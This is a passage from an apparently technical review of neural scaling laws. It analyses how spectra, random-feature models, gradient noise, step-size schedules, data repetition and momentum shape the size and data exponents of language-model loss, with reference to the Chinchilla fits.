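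| Training sequences | Size exponent | Data exponent | Implied a | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks on the random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 | 1.37 | 0.66 |
| Word pairs from real text | 0.98 | 0.55 | 1.79 | 0.19 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 | 1.18 | 0.37 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 1.07 | 0.42 |
| Real text | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.23 | 0.27 |

The size exponent falls by half from word pairs to real text, while the data exponent changes much less. The word pairs also gave the cleanest power laws, which is surprising given Kunstner and Bach's result that gradient descent on a table of word pairs has no power law. The two experiments differ in the loss function, the optimiser and the network, and Barkeshli and colleagues drew new random samples throughout training. Any of these differences might restore the power law.

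The random-graph result rules out the claim that the data must contain a power law, but it doesn't rule out the quadratic model. The curvatures in that model are those of the network's loss, and Barkeshli and colleagues did not measure them. They suggest that power laws might develop in the network's internal activations even when the data have none.

Nor does a power law in the number of steps require a power-law spectrum, as the earlier example with h_i = e^(-√i) showed. For a simpler case, suppose the values of γh_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every direction starts with the same error. The excess loss is then proportional to

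∫ λ(1 - λ)^(2k) dλ = 1/((2k+1)(2k+2)),

integrated from 0 to 1, which falls as 1/k². Sampling can produce a power law too. If a program estimates each transition in the graph by counting how often it occurs, its excess loss falls as 1/D, because averages become more accurate with more data. The transformers' data exponent of 0.75 lies below this value, so counting alone does not explain it.

The comparison with single exponentials is also a fairly easy test for a power law to pass, because a network learning 53,000 edges could have many time scales. A sum of several exponentials might look much like a power law over a limited range.

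### Deriving the data exponent from language

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the data exponent without using a spectrum. Their argument starts from how far back in the text a model can find useful information, and requires two measured quantities.

- The correlation between two tokens n places apart falls as n^(-r).
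- The uncertainty about the next token, given the n preceding tokens, approaches its limit as n^(-g).

A sample of D tokens contains random fluctuations of order D^(-1/2), so a model can detect a correlation of size n^(-r) only if it exceeds this noise. The useful context therefore extends back about D^(1/(2r)) tokens. If the model quickly learns everything within that range, most of its excess loss comes from the context beyond it. Substituting that range for n in n^(-g) gives an excess loss proportional to D^(-g/(2r)).

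| Dataset | g | r | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, short stories written by language models | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText, articles from Wikipedia | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers on increasing amounts of each text, with enough parameters and computation that data was the main constraint. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions over most of the range. The loss curves for different context lengths also coincided after rescaling, as the theory predicts.

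This is a much stronger test than fitting a formula, because no part of the prediction was adjusted to match the loss curve. The inputs are not fully independent of neural networks, though. There are too many possible contexts of ten or twenty words to count, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated g from the losses of trained language models. Models of quite different designs gave similar values, which suggests that g is mainly a property of the text. The useful context in these experiments extended to only a few dozen tokens.

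The predicted exponents are about half of those in the Chinchilla formula, but the two are not directly comparable because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated g by fitting a power law to the loss without first subtracting an irreducible error. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the irreducible error roughly halved the exponent relating loss to model size in the Pythia family of language models.

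If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, the data exponent has a different origin from the one in the quadratic. They expect their assumption of fast learning to fail for kernel methods, which have fixed features as the quadratic does, because the number of possible contexts grows too quickly with length. Their theory does not predict the size exponent.

Dębowski's earlier derivation, *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025), also starts from language. It uses Zipf's law to derive Heaps' law, under which the number of distinct words grows as a power of a text's length. From Heaps' law it derives Hilberg's hypothesis, a similar law for the information in a passage, and from that a scaling law for the loss. Each step requires explicit assumptions. Cagnetta and colleagues consider the underlying model of language highly stylised and doubt that it captures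 long-range dependencies.

### Has a measured spectrum predicted a network's exponents?

Velikanov and Yarotsky's measurements on MNIST correctly predicted the steps exponent for a network in the linear regime. Kunstner and Bach's word counts also predicted the loss of a real bigram model, although the prediction was a logarithm rather than a power law. Neither test involved a deep network that learns its own features, and neither predicted a size exponent.

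Meterez and colleagues came closest to such a test for a language model, because they also measured how the excess loss is distributed over the directions. At the end of training, the i-th direction's share of the excess loss fell as i^(-(a+b)), with a + b between 0.1 and 0.2 for the Gauss–Newton matrix and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the Hessian. To match the Chinchilla formula, a + b would have to be 1 + α, or about 1.35.

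With a ≈ 0.96, the Gauss–Newton measurement gives b near -0.8, whereas the refitted Chinchilla constants imply b = 0.4. This gap is too large for fitting error to explain. If a + b is below 1, most of the loss lies in the flattest directions. In a network with p parameters, plain gradient descent would then make little progress until about p^a steps, after which the loss would fall exponentially. The actual losses instead fell roughly as the inverse of training time towards a common limit, which Meterez and colleagues attribute to noise in the gradients.

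Part of the discrepancy may come from measuring b at the end of training. In the quadratic, b describes the initial error, but the loss that remains along direction i after k steps is proportional to

i^(-(a+b)) e^(-2γh_i k),

which falls more slowly along the list than the initial loss did, and can even rise. Near the frontier, where 2γh_i k = 1, its local exponent is only b. This could make a true sum of 1.35 look like 0.4. But the distortion changes quickly along the list and disappears well beyond the frontier, so it would not produce the same low exponent throughout a long tail.

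Measuring the error at the start of training would avoid this problem, but the curvatures of a deep network change as it learns, so the initial spectrum may have little relation to the later loss.

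## What changes if the model cannot pick the best directions?

Spectral truncation gives a model the d steepest directions, but a real network has no access to them before training. A random-feature model of width d instead trains one weight for each of d random mixtures of the underlying directions.

Write θ for the list of trainable weights and w_i for a list of d random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/d. The model's position along direction i is the product w_i·θ, and its excess loss is

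½ Σ h_i (w_i·θ - x_i)²,

where x_i is the position of the minimum. Each w_i has a length close to 1, but any two of them overlap by about 1/√d. A step that corrects the error along direction 1 therefore also moves the model along every other direction, by about 1/√d as much. Under truncation these overlaps are zero.

A model described as "random features" may still use the best directions. *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (2026) introduces its model as the random-feature model of the scaling literature, but then selects the top features, which is truncation. Li and colleagues analyse both random features and truncation and find that they scale in nearly the same way in certain regimes.

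### Random features with unlimited training

*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) leaves out training time by solving the regression exactly, so the loss depends only on the number of features d and the number of examples D. The target has weights of similar size in every direction, which means b = 0. The loss falls as d^(-(a-1)) when examples are plentiful and as D^(-(a-1)) when features are plentiful.

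With a well-chosen penalty on large weights, their simulations closely follow a constant times

(1/d + 1/D)^(a-1).

This has the same form as the coupled formula that Videau and colleagues fitted to language models, (A/N^p + B/D^q)^m, with p = q = 1 and m = a - 1. But their fits gave p and q between about 0.3 and 0.75, so only the form matches.

In this model, it is best to increase features and examples in equal proportion. Each new example lets the model learn about one more direction, and the model needs one more weight to store what it has learned. Maloney and colleagues note that this agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' equal scaling of parameters and tokens. But the trade-off is different, because their model doesn't limit computation, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues divided a fixed amount of it between parameters and tokens.

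### Adding training time

In *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) study how the loss changes during training. They want to describe a network of limited width in the regime where it behaves like a linear model. Its features are combinations of those of an infinitely wide network. Nobody knows which combinations, so they assume independent random ones, partly because this makes the problem solvable.

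They find that the effect of limited width changes during training. Early on, the gap between a model of width d and an infinitely wide one is proportional to 1/d for any spectrum. Late in training, if b is below 1, the gap is proportional to d^(-(a+b-1)), as it is under truncation. In their simulations with a = 1.25 and b = 0.25, the gap went from scaling as d^(-1) to scaling as d^(-0.5).

When a + b - 1 is less than 1, as the Chinchilla fits imply, the gap therefore starts much smaller than the size term and grows towards it, as it does under truncation. With random mixing, the loss is still not a simple sum of a size term and a steps term.

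Using random mixtures of directions makes the loss vary between models of the same width, which truncation does not. Averaging the predictions of several models removes the part of the loss caused by this randomness. Bordelon and colleagues show that a single larger model achieves a lower loss with the same compute, because it also reduces the error that all the small models share.

They also tested the theory on a real spectrum. For wide residual networks that separate images of animate and inanimate objects, they measured a ≈ 2.0 and found that the part of the task beyond direction i fell as i^(-0.15). The theory then predicts that the loss falls with compute as C^(-0.15/(1+2.0)) = C^(-0.05). The linearised networks followed this prediction closely. Networks that learned their own features improved considerably faster.

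### Four terms instead of two

Paquette and colleagues give the fullest analysis of random features. They train the model with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a few fresh random examples. They find that when a is above 1, the excess loss is a sum of four terms, up to constant factors.

| Term | Size | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Steps term | k^(-ω) | initial error not yet learned |
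| Capacity floor | d^(-(a+b-1)) if b < 1, d^(-a) if b > 1 | part of the target that no choice of weights can reach |
| Cross term | d^(-1) k^(-(1-1/a)), only if b > 1 | error of steep directions, smeared over slow ones |
| Noise term | k^(-(2-1/a)) | errors in the estimated gradients |

The steps term is the same as for truncation at unlimited width. The random mixing barely changes the steepest directions or their curvatures, so gradient descent learns them at the same rate as without mixing.

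The cross term comes from the overlaps. An overlap of 1/√d becomes 1/d when squared, so each slow direction gains a squared error of about 1/d times the total squared error, Σ x_i², which is finite if b is above 1. The added error is about equal in all slow directions, so it behaves like a second, smaller target with b = 0. Setting b = 0 in ω gives 1 - 1/a, the exponent of k in the cross term. Setting b = 0 in the size term gives d^(-(a-1)), and multiplying by 1/d gives the new capacity floor, d^(-a).

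The same reasoning explains why b = 1 is the dividing line. A slow direction's own squared error, i^(-b), drops below 1/d once i exceeds d^(1/b). If b is below 1, d^(1/b) is larger than d, so a model of width d never reaches the directions where the extra error would dominate. If b is above 1, the extra error dominates well before direction d.

For easy targets, extra width therefore helps much less when the directions are randomly mixed. With a = 2 and b = 3, doubling the width divides the approximation error by 16 for a truncated model but only by 4 for a random-feature model. The random-feature model has to represent the steep directions using mixtures, and every mixture includes unwanted amounts of the other directions.

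For b above 1, Bordelon and colleagues give a different floor, whose exponent is the smaller of a + b - 1 and 2a. The simplest test is a target entirely along direction 1. Solving the least-squares problem for this target leaves a loss of order d^(-a), which supports Paquette and colleagues.

For b below 1, random mixing raises the floor without changing its exponent. In the worked example with a = 2 and b = 0, Paquette and colleagues' formula gives a floor of about 1.23/d, compared with 0.5/d for truncation, so a random-feature model needs about two and a half times the width to match a truncated model. With the a and b implied by the printed Chinchilla constants, the floor is about twice as high as with truncation, and a match takes about seven times the width. A factor of seven is too small to explain why a language model's parameter count is at least thousands of times larger than the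 d that the quadratic needs.

Most of the noise enters early, while the loss is still large, and the squared error it causes along direction i is proportional to the curvature, i^(-a). Gradient descent then removes this error as if it were an initial error with b = a, so ω becomes 2 - 1/a. The noise term decays more slowly than the steps term only if b is greater than a. The next section covers how batch size and step-size schedules affect the noise.

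Paquette and colleagues prove these results for a deterministic approximation to the random model, and this approximation closely matches their simulations. The four-term sum is correct only up to constant factors, so it is no more accurate than its largest term, which they use to work out the best split of compute. We therefore cannot tell from their theorem whether the size and steps terms add.

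### The phases and their compute-optimal exponents

Different terms dominate for different spectra, which divides the possible pairs of a and b into four phases, two of which have subphases. In the table, C = dk is the compute budget.

| Phase | Spectrum | Terms that matter | Best width | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | a > 1, b < 1 | steps, floor | C^(1/(1+a)) | C^(-(a+b-1)/(1+a)) |
| Ib | a < 1, b < 1, a + b > 1 | steps, floor | C^(1/2) | C^(-(a+b-1)/2) |
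| Ic | a < 0.5, b > 1 | steps, floor | C^((a+b-1)/s) | C^(-a(a+b-1)/s) |
| II | a > b > 1 | steps, cross, floor | C^(b/(a+b)) | C^(-(a+b-1)/(a+b)) |
| III | b > a > 1 | noise, cross, floor | C^(1/2) | C^(-(1-1/(2a))) |
| IVa | 0.586 < a < 1, b > 1 | steps, noise, floor | C^(1/2) | C^(-a/2) |
| IVb | 0.5 < a < 0.586, b > 1 | steps, noise, floor | C^((b-a)/t) | C^(-(1-a)(a+b-1)/t) |

Here s = 3a + 2b - 2 - ab and t = 2b - a - ab. The results for Phase Ic and for the part of Phase Ib with a below 0.5 are conjectures, because Paquette and colleagues could not control the noise there.

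In every phase, two terms are equal at the best split. In Phase Ia these are the steps term and the floor, so the best policy is to train each model until it has almost stopped improving and use any further compute to increase width. Truncation gives the same exponents, so whether the model can pick the best directions does not affect the scaling for these spectra.

In Phase II, the steps term meets the cross term first, after about d^(a/b) steps. Training then reduces the loss more slowly, because gradient descent is now reducing the smeared error. Paquette and colleagues find that compute is always better used on a wider model, which has less smeared error to begin with, than on training through this stretch. For a = 2, the best-width exponent rises from 1/3 at b = 1 to 1/2 at b = 2, while truncation would keep it at 1/3.

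### Where the square-root rule comes from

In Phases Ib, III and IVa, the best width grows as the square root of compute, whatever a and b are. These phases cover a large part of the plane, and Paquette and colleagues suggest there may be a universal scaling law. They also say their result verifies the Chinchilla rule, under which parameters and tokens grow at nearly the same rate.

In Phase III, the rule follows in one line from equating the noise term and the cross term. Their exponents of k differ by exactly 1, so

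k^(-(2-1/a)) = d^(-1) k^(-(1-1/a))

gives k = d and therefore C = d². Neither a nor b survives the cancellation. With exact gradients, however, there would be no noise term. The steps term would then meet the cross term, as in Phase II, and the best width would grow as C^(b/(a+b)), which is faster than the square root. For a = 2 and b = 3, the exponent would be 0.6.

Phases Ib and IVa follow the same rule for a different reason. When a is below 1, the sum of the curvatures grows without limit as the model and the problem get larger. Stochastic gradient descent then becomes unstable unless the step size shrinks in proportion to d^(a-1). The slowest trainable direction has a curvature of about d^(-a), so learning it takes about d^a/d^(a-1) = d steps, and again C = d². With exact gradients, the step size could stay fixed and the exponent would be 1/(1+a), as in the truncated model, at least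 in Phase Ib.

The square-root rule holds across spectra but not for every algorithm, because in all three phases it depends on noisy gradients. Paquette and colleagues acknowledge that a different algorithm could change the compute-optimal curves in Phases III and IV. For a below 1, their analysis also assumes that the number of underlying directions grows in proportion to the model's width. This assumption is awkward for language, because the text does not become more complicated when someone trains a larger model on it.

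The Chinchilla data do not support the universal explanation either. In both fits the best model size grows roughly as the square root of compute, as C^0.45 or C^0.51, but the refit's excess loss falls only as C^(-0.18). The loss would fall with an exponent above 0.5 in Phase III and above 0.29 in Phase IVa. Of the three square-root phases, only Ib can produce such a slow decline. Its exponent is half the loss formula's exponent on model size, or 0.17 for the refit.

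The refit's implied a and b fall in Phase Ib, but the distinction from Phase Ia hardly matters here because, with a = 0.95, the truncated model's exponent is 0.513 and the square-root rule's is 0.5. The printed constants fall in Phase Ia, where the split is the same as under truncation, so no universal law is needed for either fit.

The cross term doesn't explain the interaction between size and data in real language models either. Videau and colleagues found that extra parameters mostly help more when there is more data. With a cross term proportional to d^(-1) k^(-(1-1/a)), extra width helps less as training removes the smeared error. Phase Ib produces an interaction of the right sign. Wider models need smaller steps, so the steps term becomes d^((1-a)ω) k^(-ω), and the disadvantage of width shrinks with training. With the refitted constants, however, the factor that depends on width is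 only about d^0.02.

### Simulations and slow convergence

Paquette and colleagues checked their exponents by running stochastic gradient descent on 32 pairs of values for a and b, with widths from 200 to 12,800. They estimated the exponents with two of the methods that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for language models. The first finds the width with the lowest loss at each compute budget. The second fits a parabola to the losses of all widths at each budget and takes its lowest point.

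Their main example lies on the boundary between Phases II and III, at a = b = 1.4.

| Quantity | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Excess loss against compute | 0.643 | 0.648 |
| Best width, from the lowest loss | 0.5 | 0.508 |
| Best width, from the parabola | 0.5 | 0.525 |

Elsewhere the loss exponents also agreed well with the theory, but the size exponents agreed less well, and the two methods sometimes disagreed. This is partly because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small change in the losses can move the best width a long way. For a = 1 and b = 1.4, where the prediction is again 0.5, the first method gave 0.51 for budgets between 10^6 and 10^8 operations. Narrowing the range to between 2 × 10^6 and 5 × 10^7 changed the result to 0.58.

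Measured exponents can also drift as the budget grows, even without random variation between runs. In another test, Paquette and colleagues removed that variation by solving the equation for the expected loss numerically, then measured the exponents in a window that they moved from small budgets to large ones. The size exponent rose from 0.450 to 0.575, and the loss exponent fell from 0.440 to 0.413. A single fit to the whole range gave 0.52 and 0.42, which does not show the drift.

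The exponents were still changing at the largest widths reachable in a day on an A100, a processor widely used to train neural networks. Convergence was especially slow near the boundaries between phases, and in Phase IV the theory requires widths larger than the experiments could reach. The paper describes this as a potential warning for scaling laws based only on measurements.

As a rule of thumb, they suggest that widths above 1,000 are enough if an error of 0.05 in the exponents is acceptable. For language models, that error is nearly as large as the gap between the two Chinchilla fits' exponents for the best model size. If a is close to 1, language models lie near the boundary between Phases Ia and Ib, where slow convergence is a particular risk.

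## What changes when gradients come from samples of data?

The derivation so far uses the exact gradient of the loss, averaged over every possible example, so C_2/k^ω depends on the number of steps. It can be read as a data term only because each step in the runs of Volkova and colleagues used the same number of tokens. Real training estimates the gradient from a batch of examples. The error in that estimate, called gradient noise, adds a fourth term to the loss and, for some spectra, also changes the data exponent.

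### When tokens can replace steps

If every step uses a batch of n new examples, then D = nk. If n is fixed, it changes only the coefficient of the steps term, not the exponent.

The exchange is less simple if the batch grows with the length of the run. With the batch sizes that Ajroldi and colleagues found best, the number of steps grows only as D^0.54, so at a fixed step size the steps term would fall as D^(-0.54ω). But practitioners usually increase the step size along with the batch size. The steps term depends on γk, which equals (γ/n)D, so if γ is proportional to n, progress depends on the amount of data and not on the batch size. Li and colleagues derive this linear scaling rule from their regression model. The rule fails once γ approaches the stability limit of 2/h_1, because a larger batch then makes each step more accurate but doesn't allow a larger step size.

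Most training runs also change the step size over time. Volkova and colleagues raised it over the first 5% of each run, held it constant, and lowered it over the last 20%. Because these percentages are the same for every run length, the step sizes sum to a fixed fraction of the peak step size times k, and D can still replace k. But they tuned the peak separately for each model size, which could make the coefficient B depend on N.

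Repeating data breaks the exchange altogether, because the steps continue while D stays the same.

### Noise along one direction, then along all of them

Consider a linear regression whose labels contain random errors, so that L* is half the variance of those errors. Along a direction with curvature h, a step whose gradient is wrong by ξ changes the distance x to (1 - γh)x - γξ. The errors average to zero and are independent from step to step, so the average of x² changes to

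(1 - γh)² x² + γ²v,

where v is the variance of ξ. Each step shrinks the noise left by earlier steps and adds some of its own. Summing the geometric series gives the contribution of noise to x² after k steps:

γv/(h(2 - γh)) × [1 - (1 - γh)^(2k)].

The variance v follows from how regression computes a gradient. For one example, the slope along a direction is the value of that feature times the prediction error. The average square of the feature is h and the average square of the error is 2L, so a batch of n examples has v ≈ 2hL/n. Li and colleagues prove that this is right up to constant factors for a broad class of features. Multiplying by ½h turns the squared distance into a loss. If γh is small, the noise along one direction adds about

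(γhL/2n) × [1 - (1 - γh)^(2k)].

Steep directions therefore collect the most noise, and they reach their final level soonest. Summing over the spectrum, with L close to L* late in training, gives

L ≈ L* + C_1/d^(a+b-1) + C_2/k^ω + (γL*/2n) Σ h_i.

The fourth term does not contain k, so at a fixed step size the loss settles at a noise floor above the quadratic's minimum. Only a smaller step size or a larger batch lowers that floor. Li and Maddison fit a quadratic with gradient noise to the losses of language models.

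The table uses the worked example with a = 2 and b = 0, assuming L* = 1, batches of 100 examples and unlimited width. It shows the sum of the steps term and the noise term for three constant step sizes.

| Step size γ | Noise term | Excess loss after 10,000 steps | Excess loss after 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0.0094 | 0.0054 |
| 0.05 | 0.0004 | 0.0144 | 0.0018 |
| 0.005 | 0.00004 | 0.0444 | 0.0045 |

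The largest step size works best in a short run, but in a long run most of its steps are spent jittering around the minimum. Lowering the step size near the end avoids having to choose between a large step and a small one. If γ stays at 0.5 for 800,000 steps and then falls linearly to zero over the last 200,000, the excess loss is about 0.0005.

The noise term in Paquette and colleagues' analysis falls with k because their labels contain no random errors, so the gradient noise fades as the loss approaches zero. They note that label noise leaves their scaling laws unchanged up to a certain scale, beyond which more compute or width brings no benefit. In *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression*, Kim, Song and Yun (2026) write the fading noise term as proportional to γ(γk)^(-(2-1/a)), where γ is the step size. For a above 1, a larger step therefore leaves less noise after k steps, because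 gradient descent also removes the early noise faster. Bach shows that, under assumptions that include Gaussian inputs, training on random samples can keep the rate k^(-ω) but requires a smaller step size than training with exact gradients.

### Why a = 1 is a threshold

Gradient noise raises the loss, and a higher loss means more gradient noise. Each unit of loss eventually produces about κ units of further loss, where κ = (γ/2n) Σ h_i. If κ is below 1, this feedback dies out and the noise floor is κL*/(1 - κ), but if κ exceeds 1, the loss grows without limit.

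When a is above 1, Σ h_i stays finite however many directions there are, so one step size is safe for every width. At a = 1, the sum grows with the logarithm of the number of directions, and below 1 it grows as that number to the power 1 - a. Because of this growth, Paquette and colleagues had to shrink γ for wider models when a is below 1. Increasing the batch size at the same rate would also work.

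The effect is mild near the threshold. If a is 0.95, as the refitted Chinchilla constants imply, and h_1 is 1, the sum is about 25 for ten million directions and about 44 for ten billion, so less than doubling the batch size compensates for a thousandfold increase in width.

### A scaling law proved for sampled data

Lin and colleagues proved in 2024 that a linear regression trained on samples can follow a law with only a size term and a data term. They assume that

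- the features are Gaussian, and the average label is a linear function of them,
- the curvatures fall as i^(-a) with a above 1, and the squared initial errors as i^(-b) with b below 1 and a + b above 1, and
- the model trains d weights on random mixtures of the features, in a single pass through D examples, one example per step.

Their step size starts at γ and halves at regular intervals. For a million examples, it halves about every 50,000 steps and ends roughly a million times smaller than it began. With D' = D/log_2 D, the length of one interval, they prove that the excess loss is, up to constant factors,

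1/d^(a+b-1) + 1/(γD')^ω + min(d, (γD')^(1/a))/D'.

The size and data exponents are the same as for exact gradients. The third term is the variance error, which the Chinchilla formula lacks. This term's numerator is the number of directions the model has learned, which is the smaller of the frontier's position and the full width d.

Along a learned direction, the noise is proportional to the current step size, so it falls each time the step size halves. This continues until the step size times h_i is about 1/D', when the steps are too small to produce much movement along that direction within an interval. The remaining noise is of order L*/D' whatever the curvature, because steep directions start with more noise but also keep responding for longer. With a constant step size, the noise would not fall with D.

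While the model is under-trained, the variance error is about γ(γD')^(b/a) times the data term.

- If b is negative, this ratio shrinks as data grows, and the variance error becomes invisible.
- If b is zero, the ratio is simply γ. Lin and colleagues describe the variance as strictly lower-order in this case too, but by their own bounds it falls exactly as fast as the data term until the model saturates. A fit would absorb it into the coefficient B.
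- If b is between 0 and 1, the ratio grows, and the variance error eventually dominates unless the initial step size falls as D' grows.

In the last case, the best γ is proportional to D'^(-b/(a+b)), as long as the model is wide enough not to saturate. The excess loss is then 1/d^(a+b-1) + 1/D'^((a+b-1)/(a+b)), again up to constants. This still has the Chinchilla form, but its data exponent is smaller than ω.

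This explains where the variance error goes. In a single pass with shrinking steps, a large model learns too few directions to fit the noise in its sample, which statisticians call implicit regularisation. Simulations with b = 0 support the predicted exponents. For a = 1.5, Lin and colleagues fitted a size exponent of 0.54 and a data exponent of 0.34, against predictions of 0.50 and 0.33. For a = 2, they fitted 1.07 and 0.49, against predictions of 1 and 0.5. Like Paquette and colleagues' result, the theorem holds only up to constant factors, so it does not prove that the terms add.

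### Step-size schedules

Li and colleagues extend this analysis to any schedule. They measure training by intrinsic time t, the sum of the step sizes so far, which generalises γk. For a above 1, the excess loss in their functional scaling law has three parts, up to constant factors: the size term d^(-(a+b-1)), the learning term (1 + t)^(-ω), and the accumulated noise

(1/n) ∫ (1 + t - z)^(-(2-1/a)) [(1 + z)^(-ω) + L*] γ(z) dz,

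integrated over all earlier times z. The step size γ(z) and the loss at time z determine how much noise enters. The first factor describes how much of it is still there at time t.

The law shows how the two goals of a schedule conflict. Large steps reduce the learning term by increasing t. Small steps at the end add less noise, while the noise from earlier steps continues to fade. The table gives the resulting data exponents, without logarithmic factors, when the model is wide enough and the peak step size is optimal.

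| Schedule | b < 0 | b > 0 | a = 2, b = -0.5 | a = 2, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | ω/(1+ω) | ω/(1+ω) | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Exponential decay | ω | (a+b-1)/(a+b) | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Warmup-stable-decay | ω | (a+b-1)/(a+b) | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The constant schedule is worst because the step size has to be small throughout a long run to keep the noise down, which slows learning. We can therefore read the data exponent β as ω only if the step size decays. If language models were trained with an optimal constant step size, a β of 0.366 would correspond to an ω of 0.58.

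Warmup-stable-decay, the type of schedule that Volkova and colleagues used, improves on exponential decay by a logarithmic factor. Under exponential decay, steps are too small to make progress for much of the run, while the long constant phase of warmup-stable-decay covers more intrinsic time. If b is negative, the decay phase can take up a shrinking fraction of the run as D grows, but if b is positive, which all three Chinchilla fits imply, the best fraction does not shrink. Kim and colleagues find that the same schedule also reduces noise for updates that use only the sign of the gradient.

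The functional law works surprisingly well outside regression. Li and colleagues fitted it to the loss curves of language models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens with a step size that dropped twice near the end. It then accurately predicted the curves of the same models under two other schedules. They also searched numerically for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss. The schedule they found resembled warmup-stable-decay, with a final step size far below the customary tenth of the peak. It beat the standard schedules when they used it to train a 1-billion-parameter model.

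The loss halfway through a long run differs from the final loss of a run half as long, because the shorter run would already have lowered its step size and reduced the effect of gradient noise. Fitting the Chinchilla formula therefore requires runs that have each finished their own step-size schedule.

### Repeated passes over the same data

Training for several passes, or epochs, separates the number of steps from the amount of data. Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, analyse the same regression as the 2024 paper, but draw each step's example from a fixed set of D. With k' = k/log_2 k, the excess loss is now, up to constants,

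1/d^(a+b-1) + 1/(γk')^ω + min(d, (γk')^(1/a))/D,

plus a fluctuation error from the random order of the examples, which vanishes for small steps. The learning term depends on k alone. The variance error grows with k, because longer training fits more directions to the same sample, and only new data reduces it.

For negative b, a single pass ends long before the variance error matters. Repeated examples then work as well as new ones for up to about D^(-b/(a+b)) passes, and the data exponent rises from ω to (a+b-1)/(a+b). With a = 2 and b = -0.5, the limit is about D^(1/3) passes and the exponent rises from 0.25 to 0.33, as simulations confirmed. For b between 0 and 1, a single pass with a well-chosen step size achieves the better exponent, so repetition does not improve it.

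Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, ask how much fresh data K passes are worth. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted a formula to language models in which K passes over D tokens are worth

D × [1 + R(1 - e^(-(K-1)/R))]

fresh tokens, with R ≈ 15.39. Four passes count as about 3.7, and endless repetition as 16.4, whatever the size of the dataset. Yan and colleagues argue that this limit should grow with D.

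Their clearest example is a regression in which each data point contains a single feature, and the i-th feature appears with probability proportional to i^(-f), where f is between 1 and a. The labels have no noise, and b is zero. One pass learns the features up to an index of about D^(1/a). Repeated passes can extend this to about D^(1/f), but most features beyond that index never occur in the sample, so repetition cannot teach them. Reaching the second index takes about D^(a/f-1) passes. Until then, a repeated pass is nearly as good as fresh data, but further passes add almost nothing. With a = 4.5 and f = 3.5, the predicted exponent for this number of passes is 0.286, and their simulations gave 0.279.

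Yan and colleagues also trained a language model with 0.3 billion parameters for 100 passes on each of five datasets, from 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, and compared the losses with a single pass over 200 billion tokens. The number of passes at which repeated data was worth 75% as much as fresh data rose with the logarithm of the dataset size, and was about 5.2 for a billion tokens. The increase supports their argument, but a tenfold range of sizes is too narrow to distinguish a logarithm from a power law with a small exponent. The main experiments used a constant step size, and they acknowledge that a decaying one may change how reuse saturates.

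### Which error does the data term measure?

The regression with repeated passes has two errors that Hoffmann and colleagues combined in one term. Optimisation error would occur even with exact gradients. Estimation error arises because the loss on a finite sample has its minimum in a slightly different place from the true loss, and further passes over that sample do not remove this error.

In a single pass, k is proportional to D, so for an under-trained model of any size, the optimisation error falls as D^(-ω) and the estimation error as D^(-(1-1/a)), apart from logarithms. The term B/D^β can represent either error, or a mixture over a limited range, and we cannot tell which from a fit to single-pass runs. Once a model has learned all its directions, its estimation error is proportional to d/D. This grows with model size, so no term in the Chinchilla formula can represent it. The overfitting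 term that Bryant and Liu added behaves similarly.

A rough estimate suggests that the data term is mostly optimisation error. In a textbook approximation for the logarithmic loss, the estimation error is the number of fitted parameters divided by twice the number of samples. If all 70 billion of Chinchilla's parameters counted as fitted, the estimation error would be 0.025, a third of the refitted data term. But plain gradient descent could have learned at most about ten million directions in Chinchilla's number of steps, and counting only those would give an estimation error of 0.000004.

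The exponents also suggest that sampling noise does not limit the loss in the Chinchilla and AdamW runs, if width really corresponds to parameters. In the single-pass regression with label noise, the data exponent can't exceed α/(1+α) for any a and b that Lin and colleagues' theorem covers, where α is the size exponent. This ceiling is 0.25 for the printed Chinchilla constants, 0.26 for the refit and 0.33 for the AdamW runs. The fitted data exponents are all higher, at 0.28, 0.37 and 0.38 respectively, and the refit exceeds its ceiling by more than four standard errors. An exponent can exceed the ceiling if the noise is still too small to matter, as it would be with batches of millions of tokens, and the steps term alone sets the slope.

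## Do better optimisers change the exponents or only the constants?

If the steps term sets the slope of the data term, a faster optimiser could either lower the coefficient B, which would save the same proportion of tokens at every scale, or raise the exponent β, which would save a proportion that grows with scale. In the second case, a forecast based on one optimiser would be wrong for another. The quadratic predicts a higher exponent for several algorithms, but Volkova and colleagues assume in their language-model experiments that only the constants change.

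### Momentum with exact gradients

Nesterov momentum adds one operation to gradient descent. Before computing the gradient at step k, it moves the parameters by 1 - 2/(k+1) times their previous displacement. This factor approaches 1 as k grows, so the parameters build up speed along directions in which successive gradients agree.

For power-law spectra, Bach proves that the excess loss then falls with exponent min(2ω, ω + 1), compared with ω for plain gradient descent. At ω = 1, where 2ω and ω + 1 are equal, the bound has an extra factor of log k.

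The two regimes come from what momentum does along a single direction. For small λ = γh, it multiplies the initial distance by roughly

(1 - λ)^(k/2) × sin(k√λ)/(k√λ).

The second factor starts to fall once k reaches about 1/√λ, whereas gradient descent needs about 1/λ steps to make the same progress. The frontier therefore reaches index k^(2/a) instead of k^(1/a), and the loss beyond it is proportional to k^(-2ω). If ω is below 1, the loss beyond the frontier is most of the remaining loss.

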